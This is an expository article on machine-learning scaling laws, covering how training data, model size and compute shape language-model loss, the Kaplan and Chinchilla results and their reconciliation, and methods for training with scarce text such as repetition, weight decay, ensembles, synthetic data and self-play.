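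Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers, collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts and other English text, and trained four standard learning methods on larger and larger parts of it. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text, and it was still rising at a billion words. Adding text improved accuracy more than switching between the four methods did. In a companion paper, they say they used a thousand times as much training data as anyone had before on this kind of problem.

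Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, estimated how often individual words occur and checked whether the estimates settled down as they read through a billion words. Many did, but some never did, which can happen when a word appears in bursts, as a politician's name does. They concluded that researchers had to pay attention to the statistical model as well as the amount of data.

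### 300 million photographs

Graphics chips became more powerful and image-recognition networks grew larger every year after AlexNet, but in 2017 researchers were still training the networks on about a million ImageNet photographs. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of using far more images. They used a private Google collection of 300 million images that software had labelled automatically, with about 20% of the labels wrong.

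The team trained 101-layer networks on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set of 300 million. They then trained each network briefly on a smaller dataset for a specific task, such as finding the objects in a picture. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. On a standard object-detection test, the network trained on the full set scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for one trained on ImageNet.

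Larger networks gained more from the extra images. On the same kind of test, switching from ImageNet to the larger collection added 3 points for a 152-layer network but only 1.9 for a 50-layer one. The number of categories mattered much less. Networks trained on 30 million images scored 31.2 with about a thousand categories and 31.9 with 18,000.

The experiment varied data and compute together. Sun and colleagues trained for four epochs on every subset, so the network with 30 times as many images also received 30 times as much training. More compute helped even without more data, as the score on the full collection rose from 35.0 after 1.3 epochs to 36.8 after four. But the team probably underestimated the value of the data. They used training settings developed for a million images, and they stopped after four of the ten planned epochs because those four took two months on 50 graphics chips.

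*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a similar comparison with a collection of nearly 3 billion images. Models trained on it did better than models trained on the 300 million, even before they had processed 300 million images. At that point neither group had seen any image twice, so the size of the collection cannot explain the difference. The larger collection must have been better in some other way, perhaps with more varied pictures or more accurate labels.

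### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured the effect of data more systematically, using about 50 years of graphics-chip time. They divided each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. For every subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error, so that a model too small for the data would not hide the benefit of more examples.

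In every field, once the training set was large enough for the model to do better than guessing, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data. The last column of the table gives the increase in data that would halve the error if the trend continued.

| Field | Training data | Exponent | Increase that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 1 to 800 photographs in each of 1,000 categories | 0.309 | about 9-fold |
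| Speech recognition | Up to 11,940 hours of speech | 0.299 | about 10-fold |
| Translation | Up to 4.5 million pairs of sentences | 0.128 | about 225-fold |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection | 0.0656 | about 39,000-fold |

All four exponents are well below the 0.5 or 1 that classical theory predicts, and they differ greatly between fields. A forecaster therefore could not use the gains from extra photographs to predict the gains from extra text.

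Better model designs lowered the error at every amount of data but barely changed the exponent. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent as each other, and so did two different speech recognisers. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, though they tried only a few designs in each field.

The speech experiments also show that model size limits the benefit of data. A recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that earlier curves could not predict how well a particular model would do, and gives a formula for error that depends on both model size and data.

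### Kaplan and colleagues' advice

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

They found a power law for each of the three quantities:

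- With plenty of data and training time, loss is proportional to 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 5.1%.
- With a large enough model, loss is proportional to 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. Doubling the data lowers the loss by 6.4%.
- With plenty of data and the best choice of model size, loss is proportional to 1/C^0.050, where C is the training compute. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%.

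Each law applies only when the other inputs are not scarce. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to get the full benefit of its size.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan and his colleagues asked how a developer should use a larger compute budget. They found that larger models learn more from each token, so it is best to train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

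This advice is consistent with the first two laws, even though they show, as *Agentic Large Language Models* also notes, that doubling the data helps slightly more than doubling the model. The law for data describes a large model that trains on a limited dataset until it stops improving, while the advice is for a developer who has as much new text as the run can use and only has to decide when to stop training.

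Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results could not all hold indefinitely. To keep a growing model from fitting the peculiarities of its dataset, the data would have to grow as C^0.54. But compute is about 6ND, so in a single pass through the data the exponents for parameters and tokens must add up to one. If parameters grow as C^0.73, data can grow only as C^0.27. The researchers calculated that their laws would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, though they thought this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

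Developers followed the advice. Four of the largest language models of 2020 to 2022 (GPT-3, Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG) had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, but all four trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. A forecaster who looked only at these models would have seen compute and model size grow while the amount of training data barely changed.

### Hoffmann and colleagues' correction

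In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best way to divide compute between model size and training data.

1. They trained models of various fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. At every level of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50.
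2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes with each. The loss was high for models that were too small, and high again for large models that had too few tokens. The sizes with the lowest loss grew as C^0.49, and the tokens as C^0.51.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs. It gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

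The formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

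The formula resembles Bottou and Bousquet's division of error into three parts. The term with N is the approximation error. The term with D combines estimation and optimisation error, because when training makes a single pass over the data, each extra batch of tokens adds both new examples and another training step.

The best split follows from the formula. When compute is fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The change is worth making as long as it lowers the first extra term by more than it raises the second, so the best point is where

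α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Combining this with C = 6ND makes model size N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and data D grow as C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, both powers are close to one half, so a developer should increase model size and data in about equal proportion.

Here is how the two studies would have a developer use a larger budget:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan and colleagues: parameters | Kaplan and colleagues: tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues: parameters | Hoffmann and colleagues: tokens |
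|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 29-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |

A forecaster using the first rule could almost ignore data, because a thousandfold increase in compute needs less than seven times as much text. Under the second rule, data has to grow as the square root of compute, so a forecast of compute also implies how much text developers will need.

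### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their rule on a small scale. They used 10²¹ FLOP to train a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, the best size under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, and the same amount to train one of about 2.8 billion, the best size under their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The large test compared Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). The formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so their compute budgets were similar but not identical.

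According to the fitted formula, Chinchilla should outperform Gopher because it was trained on more data. Gopher's limited size adds 0.052 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.251, bringing the total to about 1.99. For Chinchilla, size adds 0.083 and data adds 0.163, bringing the total to about 1.94. By these numbers, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would do no better than Chinchilla.

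Chinchilla did win, on nearly every test:

- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four.
- On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language problems, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla did worse on only four tasks.
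- On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the scores were 77.4% and 74.5%.

In 2021 a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed 63.4% more than a year early, using about the same compute as an existing model. Someone who tracked only compute would have had no reason to expect this improvement.

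Some of the gain had other causes. Chinchilla used a better update rule than Gopher, stored its parameters more precisely during training, divided text into tokens slightly differently and drew on a slightly different mixture of sources. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the first two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of text prediction. They had only these two runs at full scale, enough to show that Gopher was too large for its data but not to determine the best ratio of model size to data precisely.

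### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which reduces the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues spread this reduction over about 130 billion tokens in every run and used losses measured partway through to judge shorter training. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the learning rate had been scheduled to reach its lowest value at that point, so shorter training looked less effective than it could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

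Later replications supported the DeepMind team's rule but not the team's main explanation for why it differed from OpenAI's. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the OpenAI result, then corrected one feature at a time. They found three causes of the discrepancy: the OpenAI team had left the network's last layer out of its compute count, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to the model's size. With these corrections, their results agreed closely with the DeepMind rule, even when they did not reduce the learning rate during training.

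The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, long before this warm-up ends. Small models therefore learned slowly and appeared to need more tokens than they did, while large models lost only a small part of their training to the warm-up. This made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

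*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the disagreement to the embedding table, which only the DeepMind team included in its parameter counts. The OpenAI team's model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 is about 3,750 times as large as its model with two layers and a width of 128 if the table is left out, but only about 230 times as large if it is included. Excluding the table therefore exaggerates how fast model size grows. When Pearce and Song applied the OpenAI team's counting method to the DeepMind formula at small sizes, they got exponents close to the OpenAI team's.

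These explanations overlap, and they all concern effects that matter mostly in small models. The first study extrapolated from models where these effects were large to models where they were negligible. A power law that fits well over several orders of magnitude can still be inaccurate beyond that range.

The DeepMind study had an error too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from one of the DeepMind study's graphs and refitted the formula. The published values fitted these points poorly, and the published uncertainty ranges were far too narrow for a few hundred runs. The range for one exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. The published formula also disagreed with the study's other two methods. For a trillion-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues list 21 trillion tokens by their first method and 94 trillion by the formula.

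The refitted formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

For Gopher's compute budget, the refitted formula gives an optimum of about 70 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's own figures and to the results of the first two methods. The refit also weakens the earlier comparison with an infinitely large model. Trained on 300 billion tokens, such a model would reach a loss of 1.95, slightly better than the 1.97 predicted for Chinchilla. Gopher's predicted loss is still worse than Chinchilla's, at 2.00.

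### What still holds

*EfficientLLM* (2025) still summarises the rule of equal growth as doubling the data whenever the model doubles in size. It gives the ratio as about 20 tokens per parameter but warns that this number may vary. Hoffmann and colleagues found slightly different exponents for other training data. The exponents for parameters and tokens were both 0.50 for web text from another collection, and 0.53 and 0.47 respectively for computer code.

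In 2026 *Practical Scaling Laws* called the formula the dominant form of scaling law and tested it on several published sets of training runs. For each set, the paper fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most. The typical error was 2.3% for the DeepMind runs and 9.8% for Porian and colleagues' runs. An error of 2.3% on a loss of 2 is about 0.05, roughly the difference that the original formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The formula is therefore useful for planning a run but cannot reliably rank two models whose predicted losses are close.

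### Training beyond the compute-optimal point

The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on more data, because smaller models take less compute to run. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this in 2020, and estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

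The refitted formula can be used to compare three models that all reach Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute to run, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | about 100 | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

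Halving the model's size while keeping the same loss raises the training compute by 30% and halves the compute needed to run it. The savings make up for the extra training compute once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users, which a popular chatbot can easily do. Halving the size again requires a much larger increase in training compute, and a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of training text.

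The last row lies far outside the range of the original experiments, in which no run used more than 500 billion tokens, so its numbers are only rough. However, there is some evidence that the formula still works far above 20 tokens per parameter. One set of runs in *Practical Scaling Laws* includes models trained on up to about 640 tokens per parameter, and the typical prediction error for that set was 3.7%.

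This practice makes data more important than the compute-optimal rule implies. Going from the first row to the second takes 30% more compute but 2.6 times as much text. A forecaster who assumes 20 tokens per parameter will therefore underestimate how much text developers want, by a factor that grows as more people use the models.

### Loss and ability

All these formulas predict loss, which is not the same as ability. The average loss gives every token equal weight, so a model can improve it by predicting common phrases slightly better without getting better at solving equations. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every source DeepMind used to compare them, but it did worse on the MMLU questions in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

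Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies will appear. To predict when a model will be able to do a particular job, a forecaster also needs to know how performance on that job depends on loss. The experiments described here did not measure this for most kinds of work.

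### The assumption of fresh data

The DeepMind formula also assumes that every training token is new. By the first of the three methods, a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, but the formula doesn't account for whether that much text exists. Chinchilla's own training repeated some text, going through its largest source of web pages 1.24 times.

*Practical Scaling Laws* describes three ways the formula for loss fails when data is scarce. As the number of tokens approaches zero, the formula gives an infinite loss, but a model that has learned nothing can guess at random among the 32,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary and get a loss of about 10.4. The formula also makes a larger model always better for any fixed amount of data, although a real model can become so large that it fits its few examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Finally,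 the formula has only one symbol for data, so it counts a second pass through a book the same as a new book.

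## Experiments on whether compute can make up for scarce data

A developer who has run out of new text can still buy computing power and use it in four ways: train on the old text again, train on it differently, have a model write more text, or let a system learn from the results of its own actions. Researchers have tried all four, mostly with small models.

### Repeating the same text

The largest study of repetition is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on filtered web pages. In one comparison, they trained the largest model on about 178 billion tokens, either in a single pass or in four passes over 44 billion. The loss after four passes was only 0.5% higher. For a loss of 2, that is an increase of 0.01, a fifth of the difference that the original DeepMind formula predicts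 between Gopher and Chinchilla. The common rule that text can be used about four times with little effect on the loss comes from this study.

To predict the effect of further passes, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of tokens in the DeepMind formula with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. While R is small, a repeated token counts for almost as much as a new one. As R grows, D′ approaches 16 × U and stops there. For a collection of 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

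| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 trillion |

Going from 16 passes to 40 takes two and a half times the compute and adds only 42% to the effective data.

Making up for scarce text can take a great deal of compute. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained models on 100 million distinct tokens, roughly what remains of a Basque or Punjabi web collection after filtering. The compute-optimal model for a single pass over that much text has about 7 million parameters. Larger models trained for many passes reached less than half that model's loss, but the best of them took about 7,000 times as much compute.

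In the effective-data formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but never make the model worse. Real models can overfit, meaning they learn the peculiarities of their training text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including one with 44 passes, and their formula badly underestimated the final loss of such runs.

### Why the useful number of passes varies

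The four-pass figure can vary. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes. They compared each repeated run with the same model trained once on the same text, and with the same model trained on an equal number of new tokens. These comparisons measure the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a new one. For example, if four passes over one billion tokens do as well as one pass over 3.1 billion, the three billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2.1 billion new ones, so each is worth 0.7 of a new token.

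In the second pass the value was between 0.87 and 1.02 in every setting. After that it fell, and it fell fastest for models with little training per parameter. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones, on average, after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the number of tokens processed and N is the number of parameters. That is about five passes at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at a ratio of 300.

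The best number of passes over a fixed set of text is lower for larger models. Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same billion distinct tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with two billion parameters after about four. When they gave larger models proportionally more distinct text, the best number of passes for web pages stayed near four at every size.

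Both results follow from one quantity, R × N/U, the number of repeats multiplied by the number of parameters per distinct token. The extra loss from repetition was roughly proportional to this quantity. Four passes are three repeats, and 20 tokens per parameter over four passes means 5 distinct tokens per parameter. The quantity is therefore 3/5, and the extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte (another unit of prediction error). This agrees with the earlier finding that four passes did little harm. Other researchers had reported serious damage from repetition, but they had repeated a small part of the data many times, which makes the quantity much larger for that part.

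The order of the repeats also mattered. When Chai and Xiong showed each block of text several times in a row instead of once per pass, the error rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than the increase from four well-spaced passes. Repetition became harmful sooner with computer code than with prose. After 16 passes over code, a small model was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best, whereas a model trained on books had not begun to get worse.

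### Counting distinct text and text processed

Two papers from 2026 rewrite the formula for loss so that a second pass no longer counts as new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* keeps the DeepMind formula and adds a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

The third term depends on the total number of tokens the model processes, including repeats, so it always falls with more training. The last term is the harm from overfitting. It is zero for a single pass and grows with each repeat, faster when the model is large compared with the amount of distinct text. P is a constant fitted to the runs. Repeating tokens therefore lowers the third term but raises the last, and beyond some point the harm exceeds the benefit.

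*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* tests a more flexible version of this formula by following its advice. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, three formulas recommend three different runs:

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind formula, counting repeats as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
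| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had given nearly the opposite advice, to add passes over the data slightly faster than parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* attributes the difference to constants that Muennighoff's team had taken from DeepMind's runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the team's single-pass results, while constants refitted to the same results explained 99%. After the refit, the apparent penalty on large models almost disappeared.

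*Practical Scaling Laws* makes the separation more complete, with one symbol for distinct examples (D) and another for examples seen (T). It adds up three shortfalls:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

The first is large when the model is too small, the second when training is too short, and the third when the model is too large for its data. The lower-case letters and exponents are constants fitted to the training runs. The loss then lies between its minimum E and the loss of random guessing, L₀:

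L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h).

A second pass over the data raises T and leaves D unchanged. The overfitting term here does not grow with the number of passes, because the paper records the lowest loss at any point in a run, which is where a sensible developer would stop training. The penalty formula instead describes the loss at the end of the run.

With separate symbols, a developer can compare the price of an example with the price of computation. *Practical Scaling Laws* calculates the best run for a fixed budget as new tokens become more expensive. The first column shows how much compute the price of one token would buy.

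| Price of one new token | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ FLOP, as for web text | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 |
| 10¹² FLOP, as for licensed text | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ FLOP, as for experts' work | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 |

If tokens cost as much as web text, the developer can do without almost two thirds of them with no visible drop in performance, but if they cost as much as experts' work, repeating data no longer makes up for the missing tokens. The constants in the paper's overfitting term are illustrative, so the table indicates the direction of the change but not its size. The run in the last row would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while all the paper's training runs together used about 6 × 10¹⁸.

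### Training differently on fixed text

Developers can also use compute to get more from each pass over the data. One family of methods, called regularisation, reduces how closely a model fits the peculiarities of its training text. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if updates from the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

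Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model they could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings and the best number of passes over the data for each model size, the lowest loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, loss kept falling as model size increased, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the ordinary method would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text.

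Their second method, called ensembling, was to train several models separately from different random starting values and average the models' predictions. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the ordinary method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues give 5.17 times in their abstract, but that figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. They found similar savings in data when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

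An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a new model the size of one member on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

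Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the usual settings averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold saving of data, but part of it comes from better settings. Processing the text in smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the comparison model was trained without this change.

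*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* suggests that weight decay helps by reducing overfitting. At ten times the usual strength, the overfitting constant P was about 70% smaller. But strong weight decay also raised the loss of models that saw their text only once, so it is worth using only when compute is plentiful compared with data.

Under the DeepMind rule, the need for text grows as the square root of compute, so a fivefold saving of text would support about 25 times as much compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite, training compute rises 25-fold in a little over two years. A saving that stays at fivefold would therefore only postpone a shortage of text by about that long.

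### Diffusion language models

In 2025, two groups of researchers reported that diffusion language models gain much more than ordinary ones from repeated training on the same text. An ordinary model learns to predict each token from the earlier ones, while the diffusion models they studied learn to fill in tokens hidden at random. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has something new to predict in the same text. When text was scarce and the models trained on it many times, the diffusion models reached a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

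Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the result and then changed one setting. The models had 257 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual strength | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Most of the reported advantage of diffusion models thus came from comparing them with ordinary models that were overfitting. The second row does not prove that ordinary models are better, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its loss, and Xu and colleagues tuned more of the settings for the ordinary model.

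Hiding tokens still helped when Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both the complete text and a copy with random gaps, in addition to using strong weight decay. The loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. It directly trades compute for data, because each batch goes through the model twice.

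Xu and colleagues also found that extra text lowered the loss of large models more than that of small ones. The DeepMind formula implies equal reductions, because it adds one term for the model's size to another for its data. Xu and colleagues' formula combines the effects of limited size and limited data in a single term. Fitted to runs with up to 300 million distinct tokens, it predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the DeepMind formula.

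### Text written by models

A language model can generate any amount of text, and although that text contains only what the model has learned, it may be easier to learn from than the original. Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters to generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The new model was clearly better than the first, although both had learned from the same real text. They suggest that the new model in effect combines two models, as an ensemble does.

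Rewriting existing text is a more common method. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had an existing model restate web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. Models trained on a mixture of original and restated pages reached a given performance about three times faster than models trained on the noisy originals alone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). A model answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the same text, compared with 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritings.

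In both experiments, the new text doesn't come from compute alone, because the model that does the rewriting was itself trained on a large collection of text and may add knowledge from it. A developer who counts only the original documents will overestimate how much rewriting reduces the need for data.

Training repeatedly on generated text can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. The output got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

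Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of real text, and a model generates 10,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on this sample will not learn the word, and neither will later models trained only on that model's output. Rare things therefore disappear first. Errors also carry over, because each model is trained on the previous model's output as if it were real text.

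This result depends on throwing the real text away. In the same study, the damage was much smaller when each generation kept 10% of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it, and the models did not collapse. They also proved that adding data this way keeps the error below a fixed limit for a simple linear model. Kim and colleagues point out that the models in these comparisons did not have equal compute or equal data, so the results support the claim that a developer can avoid collapse more strongly than the claim that generated text helps.

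Text of another kind can also replace some of the scarce text. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of an English training set with computer code and tested the models only on English tasks. Up to half of the tokens could be code without lowering the scores. This reduces the amount of English text needed, but the code is also data that people had to write.

### Go

The board game Go is the clearest case in which compute produced the data. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from about 160,000 games between human players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It was given the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

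For each move, the program searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by a neural network. The search usually found a better move than the network alone would have. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the move the search had selected and the eventual winner. The improved network guided later searches, which produced better training examples. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

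At about 200 moves each, those games required roughly 1.6 trillion simulated continuations. Most of the compute went into making the examples and little into learning from them. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero needed about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as GPT-3.

The researchers also trained the same kind of network on moves by human professionals. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. In Go, compute more than made up for the missing human data, because the program could use the rules to determine without error who had won.

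### Reasoning models

Mathematics and programming come closest to such reliable scoring outside games. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests, without judging how the system reached its result. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used such checks to train a language model without giving it worked solutions. The model attempted each problem several times, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. On a difficult American school competition, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

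The model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so reinforcement learning added to human text and did not replace it. AlphaGo Zero could learn from random moves because every game has a winner, but a model that produces random characters will never solve an algebra problem and so will never receive a reward.

How much does further compute help? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on this question. They measured the share of held-out problems a model solves. That share cannot exceed 100%, so they did not fit a power law. They used an S-shaped curve:

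share solved = S + (A − S)/(1 + (M/C)^B).

S is the share of problems the model solves at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. If S is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the model solves 40% of the problems at compute M, 50% at three times M and 56% at nine times M.

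When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the curve correctly predicted the second half. Many changes to the training method affected only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. So for a given method and set of problems, extra compute eventually stops helping, much as it does when a model trains on repeated text.

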